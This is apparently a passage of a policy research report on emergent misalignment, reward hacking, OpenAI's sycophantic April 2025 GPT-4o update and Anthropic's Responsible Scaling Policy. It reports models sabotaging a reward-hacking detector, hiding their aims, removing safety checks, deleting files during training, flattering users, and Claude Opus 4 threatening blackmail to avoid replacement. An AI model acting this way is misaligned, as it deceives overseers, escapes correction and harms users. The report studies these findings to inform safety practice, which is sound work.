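Ten features had a strong effect. The strongest was most active on pretraining passages that quote morally questionable characters, so Wang and colleagues called it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up made ordinary GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and turning it down in the misaligned models removed most of the bad answers. Several of the other features related to sarcasm, including one that responds to long passages of joke advice.

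Their explanation starts with pretraining, where a model learns to imitate many kinds of character because its text is full of them. Fine-tuning on bad advice then makes the model more likely to give bad advice, and one easy way to do that is to strengthen a character who would give it. But that character also has opinions about power, crime and other people, and the model picks those up too. The character is a learned proxy, much like "go right" for the CoinRun agent.

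Results from reinforcement learning support this. A model fine-tuned on thousands of bad answers might copy traces of malice in them, but in reinforcement learning it gets only a score. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini with a grader that rewarded wrong answers, and it too became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes adopted what it called a "bad boy persona". A score contains too little information to describe a persona, so the model must already have had something like one available.

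Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination. Turning up single features produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The mechanism may involve more than a change of character. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a compatible account, proposing that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct.

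### Do the internal signs come first?

A safety commitment could use the toxic persona feature if its activity rose before the model's behaviour changed, and Wang and colleagues have some evidence that it does. They trained separate models on sets of 6,000 examples, each with a different proportion of good and bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice was bad, or 75% of the code. The feature was already clearly more active with 5% bad examples (300 of the 6,000), when the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test.

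The feature is therefore more sensitive than the test. But each mixture produced a separate finished model, so the experiment shows that the feature responds to a smaller amount of bad data, but not that it moves earlier within one training run. Wang and colleagues also knew which feature to watch, because they had already studied models that misbehaved. To check whether they could have found it without that knowledge, they searched using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona was among the 100 features that had risen most, a list short enough for a person to read through. They could not say whether this would work for a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had yet seen.

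In two papers from 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment in much smaller models. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while staying coherent. They also reproduced the effect with a tiny LoRA add-on attached to a single part of the model, which made the training simple enough to follow step by step. The add-on's weights changed direction abruptly, within a narrow window of steps. Soligo and colleagues also found a single direction in the model's internal activity that they could remove to make many differently trained models better aligned.

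That abrupt turn looks like part of the change, not an advance sign of it. The gradient norm, which measures the size of the correction computed at each training step, is a better candidate for a warning. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) cites work by Arnold and Lörch in which the gradient norm peaked well before behaviour shifted.

Other researchers have had trouble finding these signals. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment in a 14-billion-weight model but saw no clear peak in the gradient norm. They trained the model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. The add-on turned sharply only in the first phase, so the turn did not reliably accompany misalignment.

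Rao and colleagues also cast doubt on how easily developers can repair the damage. Wang and colleagues had nearly eliminated misaligned answers with 35 steps of training on good examples. Rao and colleagues' results at first looked even better: about 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model and protect it against the next round of risky advice. They then noticed that their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, most of the rapid repair disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

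Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of an alarm based on a model's internal activity, in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They measured how far that activity had drifted along seven directions, such as honesty and power-seeking, and trained a program to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from the drift. They tested this monitor every ten training steps on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, and counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 5 of 251 safe ones.

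The monitor was accurate but rarely early. Of 24 runs that became dangerous, it went off before the behaviour crossed the danger threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. Nghiem and colleagues therefore recommend using it to decide when to run behavioural tests, which take more resources than the monitor.

All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous. The 12 runs that stayed safe produced none, but they supplied only 156 checkpoints. By the rule of three, the false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, or higher because checkpoints from the same run resemble each other. The monitor also generalises poorly. It missed every dangerous checkpoint when its developers applied it unchanged to a larger Qwen model, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training started. The developers did not test it on reinforcement learning.

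A developer may not need a forecast if it can catch the change quickly and return to an earlier checkpoint. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and found that models usually learned to write insecure code first and became misaligned later. In one run, the 671-billion-weight model had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved normally, but its behaviour then deteriorated sharply. In five of the seven runs with emergent misalignment, stopping in time would have avoided it while giving up no more than a tenth of the task. This never worked for models trained on medical advice, because misalignment set in when they were on average only 39% of the way through.

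### Reward hacking in production training

One objection is that no developer would train a model on thousands of deliberately bad answers. Wang and colleagues accept that the set-up is artificial, and their results partly support the objection. When they fine-tuned GPT-4o on real human errors, such as vulnerable functions from public software and poor answers to mathematics questions, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, excluding those from models that had become incoherent. Vetter and colleagues found that human-written text about villains did not reliably cause the effect, but question-and-answer pairs that a model had generated from the same text did.

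Reward hacking is a more realistic route, because no one has to supply the bad examples. If a coding task has a flawed grader, RL will reward the model for exploiting the flaw. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied the effects of such training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They chose coding tasks from the company's real training runs that they knew a model could cheat on. One cheat was to end the program with a success signal before any test had run.

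The researchers introduced the model to the cheats, either by adding documents describing them to its pretraining text or by mentioning them in the prompt. RL then reinforced the cheating, and the model soon cheated almost every time it could.

The model's scores on a range of misalignment tests rose at about the point where it learned to cheat. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses included reasoning about hiding its real aims behind good behaviour. It cooperated with people who had plainly malicious plans. The researchers also had it work as a coding agent on part of their own project, a tool for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to make the tool less effective. The RL had not rewarded this kind of deception or sabotage.

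MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave the model ordinary safety training, in which people's preferences about chat responses determine the reward. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations that resembled that training, but much of the misalignment remained on agentic tasks, where it worked with files and tools. This is arguably the paper's most worrying result, because a tester would probably look first at the behaviour that the training had fixed. Safety training on a wider variety of tasks worked better, and so did preventing the cheating altogether.

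The simplest remedy, called inoculation prompting, changed about a line of the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment at the end of training was 75% to 90% lower. When cheating is allowed, learning to cheat need not make the model dishonest in general. As in the security-class control in Betley and colleagues' experiment, the conduct stays the same and only its meaning changes.

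This partly answers the objection. The tasks and the kind of training were real, but the researchers had directed the model towards the cheats and chosen tasks that rewarded cheating. The study shows that reward hacking in realistic training can lead to sabotage, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens when nobody sets up the cheating. OpenAI has since reported misaligned behaviour in models it was developing for ordinary use.

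### Replications, and harm done during training

Attempts to repeat the Anthropic result on open models have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026), working with the safety organisation Redwood Research, trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. The prompt contained hints about how to cheat. Misalignment rose as the model began to cheat, and did not rise in runs where it never learned to. With an inoculation prompt, the cheating models ended up about as well behaved as those that had never cheated.

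Jose and Stastny acknowledge that an earlier outside replication found no measurable benefit from that prompt. Another team trained open models to cheat on a wide variety of coding tasks, without telling them how, and saw almost no misbehaviour beyond the cheating. A version of o3-mini that cheated on about 80% of programming tasks scored 0% on Wang and colleagues' main misalignment test, but it was more likely than an honest version to claim to have used tools it did not have and to remove safety checks that got in its way. Cheating is therefore linked to wider misconduct in some models, but the link can be weak or missing in others, and nobody can yet predict which models will show it.

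Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model before RL began. They trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model seemed to adopt this view, as its responses praised reward hacking, defended it in debate and approved of the model's own cheating. After RL, it was more misaligned than models that had not been trained on the documents, scoring between 0.37 and 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.25 to 0.36. A developer relying on the model's stated attitudes would have expected it to be less misaligned than those models.

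Most of these studies test a model after training, but a model may also do harm while RL is still under way. In *The Missing Half*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful acts in the code that models wrote while training on ordinary programming problems, where the reward depended only on solving the problem. They varied the background information in the prompt, for instance by mentioning that the developers recorded the model's accuracy in a file and might abandon it if it did badly, or that a colleague's career would suffer if a rival model succeeded. They then checked whether the model altered records, deleted files, used up computing resources or sent data outside.

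They wrote 108 such prompts in three groups. The first group told the model outright to do something harmful, the second hinted at it, and the third gave only the background. For four of the eight set-ups they tested, the table shows the percentage of prompts that led to at least one harmful act during training.

| Model | Told to | Hint | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100.0 | 85.6 | 74.4 |
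| Qwen3-14B | 91.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 33.3 | 21.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning first | 20.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The 74.4% is less alarming than it sounds, because a training run counted if it contained even one harmful program among a great many. The models are also small, and the prompts gave them a motive that a normal training prompt would not. The lower figures for the reasoning model may be encouraging, though Zhang and colleagues had the resources for only one run per prompt for models of that type. Still, the study establishes that a model can act destructively in training without being rewarded for it.

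### What a threshold would have had to measure

Frameworks in force when MacDiarmid and colleagues published, in November 2025, mostly set their thresholds by ability. The closest that four of them came to covering such a finding was this:

| Developer | Nearest threshold at the time | Would the finding have met it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model can do the work of a junior AI researcher; Anthropic must then make a written case that misaligned goals pose an acceptable risk | No, because the duty depends on ability |
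| OpenAI | Levels of ability in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement; "undermining safeguards" is a topic for research, with no threshold | No |
| Google DeepMind | The model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control | Probably not, because this too is an ability |
| xAI | The model lies in at least half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure | Possibly, but the misalignment studies used other tests |

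Only xAI's threshold concerned what a model tends to do. It applied to release, covered only lying, and was very lenient, since a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. Microsoft's catch-all condition for halting might also have applied, but it included no measurement for determining when it was met.

Bengio and colleagues record that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The companies treated doubt about a model's abilities as a reason to act, but had no comparable rule for doubt about its tendency to behave harmfully.

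The rules on when to test would not have caught this behaviour either. Fine-tuning on 6,000 examples uses a negligible fraction of the compute that went into GPT-4o, so it would fall far below Anthropic's fourfold trigger for a new assessment. A usable trigger would have had to depend on the kind of training, with any new fine-tuning data or set of RL tasks leading to new tests of behaviour.

For RL, the most practical thing to measure was probably the rate of reward hacking. It rose together with misalignment in both the Anthropic study and Jose and Stastny's replication, and a developer can often detect reward hacking by checking whether a program that passed really solves the problem. A developer could have promised to pause a run and test the latest checkpoint if more than a stated share of successes turned out to be cheats, without needing to know what else the cheating might lead to.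 But models trained with inoculation prompting cheat constantly and are otherwise fairly well behaved, so a high cheating rate is a reason to test the model, and only the test results can justify a longer halt.

That test would have had to include agentic work, since Anthropic's model, after its safety training, would have passed a test made up only of chat questions. It would also have needed about 300 independent tasks at each checkpoint to catch a behaviour that occurs 1% of the time, by the rule of three. Finally, it would have needed a comparison model given similar training without the suspect data or the cheating, like Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code versions, to separate the effect from the small decline that any fine-tuning can cause.

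Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a procedure of this kind in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Before training starts, the developer chooses a quantity to monitor, its acceptable range and the response to a breach. If the quantity leaves that range, the developer goes back to an earlier checkpoint, changes the data or the method, and tests again. Researchers have tried the individual steps, but Barez and colleagues know of no published system that carries out the whole procedure on a large model. They also warn that nearly all the evidence for internal early-warning signs comes from researchers who looked back through saved checkpoints, already knowing what had happened.

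## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ordinary product work can also produce unwanted behaviour, without a researcher supplying bad examples or setting up a way to cheat. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively and endorsed their bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

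OpenAI published two accounts of what had happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was short and mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was published on May 2 and described the training and review in detail. Willison (2025), a programmer and blogger who had found the first account thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage.

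### A new reward signal

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each one, staff tested many small changes separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

During reinforcement learning, several reward signals score each response on matters such as whether it is correct, safe and consistent with the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. This was sensible to try, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to give better ratings to answers that agree with them.

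The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up this way. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of the main signal and the user rating, and the model can give either a frank answer or a flattering one.

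| Answer | Main signal | User rating | Total, ratings weighted 10% | Total, 25% | Total, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each add 15 percentage points to the weight on ratings, the frank answer still scores higher with either change alone. With both, the flattering answer scores higher and training pushes the model towards it, which is close to reward hacking. A developer that tested each change separately would have seen no problem.

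OpenAI wrote that the model not only flattered users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a more serious example from Bloomberg, in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of a user pretending to have an eating disorder.

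### What the review found

Before release, OpenAI ran the update through its offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts to measure skills such as math and coding, along with chat performance and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests the company used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet made this research part of its release process.

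The safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered harm that malicious users might attempt, along with some high-stakes questions on subjects like suicide and health. Someone who shares a poor business plan and hopes for encouragement is not malicious, so the tests had little chance of catching the model's flattery.

OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The winning version was called HH internally, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

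Much of the trial's support for the update was not independent, because OpenAI had trained the model on thumbs-up ratings and then used them as one of the trial's measures. A model that had learned to please raters would be expected to do well. Enrolling more users would have made the results more precise but would not have corrected this overlap.

The remaining check was hands-on testing by experienced staff, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". Some testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in this testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, which thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened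 a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

Both accounts may be true if some testers noticed the sycophancy without being asked to look for it. The difference still matters, because in OpenAI's account the company overrode a vague unease, while in the newspaper's it overrode people who had correctly identified the problem. Either way, OpenAI released the update because users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call".

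### The rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately, and by Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, a process that took about 24 hours.

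OpenAI could roll back the update because it had kept the earlier version and runs ChatGPT on computers it controls. A developer that had published a model's weights for download could not have recalled them.

OpenAI described the earlier version as more balanced, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries it was a late-March update, known internally as GG, that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had gone too far. OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

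Signs of trouble appeared before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a series of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. At the time, the company's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. HH's flattery was so blatant that the public noticed it within hours, but a model with a milder form of the same fault had been in use for weeks.

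### Why no if-then commitment applied

OpenAI ran its Preparedness Framework tests only on models that might be at the frontier of ability, and the April update was a routine change to a model almost a year old. Testing it would not have helped, because the framework had no threshold for flattery.

Sycophancy was already a known hazard, however. A researcher had described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021, Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, and OpenAI's own Model Spec explicitly discouraged it. But OpenAI lacked a test, a level at which the result would count as a failure, and a promise about what it would do if the model failed. Of the four parts of an if-then commitment, it had only the fallback, which was an older version to return to.

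One fawning reply does little harm, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI acknowledged that many had started using it for deeply personal advice, which had been much less common a year earlier. A framework written for catastrophes may not be the right place to address flattery. An ordinary release rule with the same four parts would have been enough.

### What OpenAI promised, and what followed

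In its first account, OpenAI promised to train the model away from sycophancy, let more users test updates before release, widen its evaluations and offer a choice of personalities. In its second, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes run an early trial for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

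OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that August, reports an offline sycophancy test on which GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the model that replaced it as the default scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early trials with real users, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the offline result may somewhat overstate the improvement. The model could have learned to avoid flattery that the grader detects while keeping subtler forms.

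Later publications are less informative. Soon after GPT-5's release, OpenAI made it "warmer and friendlier" and announced that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. OpenAI was evidently still testing for sycophancy then, but its safety documents for GPT-5.1 (November 2025), GPT-5.3 Instant (March 2026) and the August 2026 ChatGPT update contain no sycophancy score.

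OpenAI does test for related harms. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, it introduced evaluations of how ChatGPT responds to signs of psychosis or mania and to unhealthy emotional attachment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) confirms that these became part of the safety review before release. However, a fawning answer may not violate any policy, and Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, complains that OpenAI's mental health measures only check whether the model violated one.

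OpenAI has been fairly good about announcing small changes. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* covers a change of tone in February 2026 that Altman called "not a huge change". Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the release notes for a later style update, which describe improvements and a discontinued feature but no weaknesses in the model's behaviour.

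The promise to block launches is the most important, but it is also the hardest to check because a blocked launch may leave no public trace. OpenAI released several models after they did worse than their predecessors on the new tests. The figures below are the percentages of responses that broke OpenAI's policies in deliberately difficult conversations. The August 2026 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). The tests changed between the two releases, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

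| Release | Test | Previous version | New version | Trial with users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health | 5.6% | 11.7% | Slightly better, low confidence |
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Emotional reliance | 1.4% | 5.5% | Slightly worse, low confidence |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% | No increase in bad responses |

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the model did worse on self-harm tests, but OpenAI released it after seeing no increase in bad responses among trial users. On the surface, this closely resembles the April 2025 decision, when one kind of test also suggested a problem and the A/B trial results looked good.

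The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI. The newer trials count harmful responses, which is a much better way to assess safety than asking whether people liked the model. GPT-5.6 Sol also did better on the self-harm test than the version ChatGPT had been using in May. But these harms are rare, and OpenAI admits in the GPT-5.1 addendum that its trial measurements have wide error bars. The company estimates that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. A trial with 10,000 users would include about seven of them, too few to reveal anything but a drastic change. If such a trial finds no increase in harmful responses, that is weak evidence against a statistically significant decline in safety scores on a test designed to detect them.

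Courts may examine OpenAI's earlier decisions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued the company that August. *Sycophancy*, a July 2026 report in the Italian trade magazine Digitalic, describes the case as heading for a jury, with the parents alleging that the product was defective and its safety testing was compressed. Adam died on April 11, two weeks before the April update came out, so the case concerns GPT-4o more generally. 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese archive of AI incidents, lists seven more suits from November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and manipulative. Claims like these give a company a reason to take its testers' written warnings seriously, but perhaps also a reason to put fewer warnings in writing.

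### Should testers be able to block a release?

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and the A/B trial over the testers' vibe checks. The case for giving testers a veto is strongest when the other evidence would all miss the same problem. In April 2025 the testers were the only part of the review that could have noticed the flattery, since the offline tests did not measure it and it scored well in the trial. Waiting would also have done little harm, because nobody urgently needed a new personality for ChatGPT.

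But the April case is famous because the testers turned out to be right. Outsiders don't know how often the same people disliked an update that proved harmless. Suppose one update in 20 is harmful, and testers object to 80% of the harmful ones and 20% of the rest. Out of 100 updates, they would object to four of the five harmful ones and 19 of the 95 harmless ones, so about five in six objections would be false alarms. These rates are guesses, but any check for a rare problem produces many false alarms unless it is very accurate.

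Impressions of a model's tone are probably not very accurate. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observes that even subtle changes to a chatbot can provoke a backlash. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, some users complained that it was cold and that they had lost a friend, although experts judged it safer. Testers who had spent years making ChatGPT warmer might also have felt that GPT-5 was off, and a veto based on that feeling could have kept the more sycophantic GPT-4o in use longer.

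False alarms do much less harm if an objection leads to a test instead of a cancelled release. The tone team's complaint, as the newspaper describes it, was specific enough to test. Staff could have written 100 prompts containing bad plans and counted how many each version endorsed. If the old version had endorsed 10 and the new one 30, the difference would have been very unlikely to arise by chance. The test might have taken a few days, and under the guessed rates above, OpenAI would have had to run it for 23 of every 100 updates.

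In May 2025, OpenAI promised to let testers' impressions block a launch, but it didn't specify whose impressions count or what evidence would lift the block. Without those details, the people deciding on a release can still weigh an objection against a trial in which users liked the update and ship it anyway, as they did with HH.

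## Anthropic's promise to pause, from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI had never promised to hold back a model that flattered its users. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made a promise about more serious dangers in September 2023, well before its models posed them. It said it would pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. It revised the policy containing this promise three times, dropped the promise in February 2026, and still delayed a training run nine months later.

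### The 2023 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023. According to GovAI, it was the first framework of its kind published by an AI company. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Each level required stricter safeguards than the one below. ASL-1 was for systems that pose no serious risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 was for the language models of the time. A model would reach ASL-3 if it made catastrophic misuse substantially more likely than a search engine or textbook does, or if it showed early signs of being able to act on its own.

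Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because, it later explained, safeguards were hard to specify for models several generations away (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, it promised to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below. The policy could therefore omit a hazard in 2023, as long as someone described it before Anthropic came too close to building a model that posed it.

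Anthropic also promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. The tests had to leave a sixfold buffer, so a model that passed could grow sixfold in effective compute without reaching the threshold. Since the next test was due after fourfold growth, this left a margin for error of 1.5 (6 divided by 4).

Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling" of new models, delay their release, or both, if it could build them faster than it could put the required safeguards in place (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The only exception tied to competitors was for an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was close to causing a global catastrophe.

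### Revisions in 2024 and 2025

When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had replaced a specified test of autonomy without updating the policy. It also found that some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as having the model reason step by step, and that in one field it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

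Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three days hardly mattered, but the missing elicitation could have mattered, since step-by-step reasoning had greatly raised PaLM's score in mathematics.

In version 2.0, effective October 15, 2024, Anthropic extended the longest interval between tests from three months to six. It had found that the shorter interval left its teams too little time to improve the tests. It also dropped the sixfold buffer, because the science of testing was not good enough to support an exact figure.

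A less conspicuous change turned out to matter more. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic ran tests it had specified in advance, but now it had to make an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. One reason, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), was that predefined tests may miss emerging risks.

Version 2.0 also widened the exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own models, and press the US government to act.

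In March 2025, with version 2.1, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance. It argued that dangerous abilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Reviewing the whole list may be a better way to notice a hazard nobody had thought of. But the old promise had a deadline, and Anthropic dropped that promise less than two months before it first needed ASL-3.

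### Claude Opus 4 and the burden of proof

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on May 22, 2025, and applied its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. It applied them because it could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. It had not established that the model could do so.

This rule reverses the usual burden of proof by requiring extra safeguards unless the developer can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. If safeguards were required only once tests showed the ability, the developer could release a model without them while still unsure whether it has the ability. Because it is hard to prove that an ability is absent, a developer that follows this rule will sometimes add safeguards to a harmless model.

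The evidence on Claude Opus 4 was ambiguous. Anthropic's system card for the model describes a trial in which people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. But writing a plan is much easier than carrying it out, and Anthropic could not tell from such scores whether real attackers would succeed more often.

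Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a physical laboratory, but found those results ambiguous too. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are released before the results are in. Karnofsky wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that nine months after the release, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer explained if-then commitments, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the later rewrite of its policy.

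Whether "cannot rule out" is a sensible trigger depends on the response it requires. Suppose, with invented figures, that applying safeguards means a loss of 1 unit and releasing a dangerous model without them means a loss of 100. The safeguards are then worth applying if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 1%. If the response is instead a long pause that means a loss of 50 units, the chance has to exceed 50%. A company that had to stop training whenever it was in doubt might never resume. Anthropic was able to act on doubt in May 2025 because, as it later reported, the ASL-3 safeguards came at a reasonable cost.

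The safeguards were mainly stronger protection against theft of the weights and classifiers, which are programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. The classifiers slowed the product down, sometimes blocked innocent users, and needed cooperation from many departments with other priorities. Karnofsky credits the policy with much of the work on them, because a written requirement got those departments to cooperate.

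Eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 to stop theft by any sophisticated insider or by any employee working for a foreign state. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state. Anthropic argued that the weapons risk came from large numbers of people getting around the classifiers, and that few employees were in a position to steal the weights. That is plausible for this risk. But a standard is a weak constraint if the company can narrow it a week before it applies, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic changed requirements when they were inconvenient.

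Anthropic's decision to apply ASL-3 was cautious, but the safeguards themselves had a gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations with the models for eleven months between May 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in August 2026.

### Behaviour that no threshold covered

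The system card describes other problems that testers had found in Claude Opus 4. Early versions would follow an operator's instructions to do serious harm, such as helping to plan a terrorist attack. Anthropic traced this partly to a fine-tuning dataset it had accidentally left out, and largely fixed the problem. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that an early version schemed and deceived so readily that Apollo advised against releasing it, even within Anthropic.

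Some unwanted behaviour remained in the final version. In one test, the model acted as an assistant at a fictional company and learned from emails that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible for the replacement was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs, even when the new system was said to share its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the figure does not indicate how often this would happen in ordinary use. The test does show a propensity that nobody had planned and that the policy did not address.

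The policy required Anthropic to deal with misaligned goals only once a model could replace an entry-level AI researcher, and Anthropic did not think Claude Opus 4 could. The policy therefore required no action when the model resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs, although it did require expensive safeguards after an inconclusive result on biology.

In October 2025 Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, although it was not required to. It described the report as practice for obligations it might face later. The report covered Claude Opus 4, which had by then been in public use for five months, and its successor, Claude Opus 4.1. Anthropic rated the risk from the models' misaligned actions as very low but not fully negligible. METR, an outside organization, examined the report's argument in *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

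Anthropic then extended the "cannot rule out" approach to AI research. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, the company was finding it increasingly hard to show that its models could not do an entry-level researcher's job. It promised to write a sabotage report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model crossed the threshold. It wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

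### Version 3.0: what Anthropic promises alone

Two weeks later, on February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. The new version separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Threshold | What Anthropic promises alone | What it recommends for the whole industry |
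|---|---|---|
| Significant help for people with basic training in making chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Significant help for expert teams in making weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes | Apply ASL-3 protections to more uses; find the most worrying routes and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that could stop state-backed thieves |
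| Models trusted with enough access to commit high-stakes sabotage | Describe the models' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk in public reports | A strong argument that models will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
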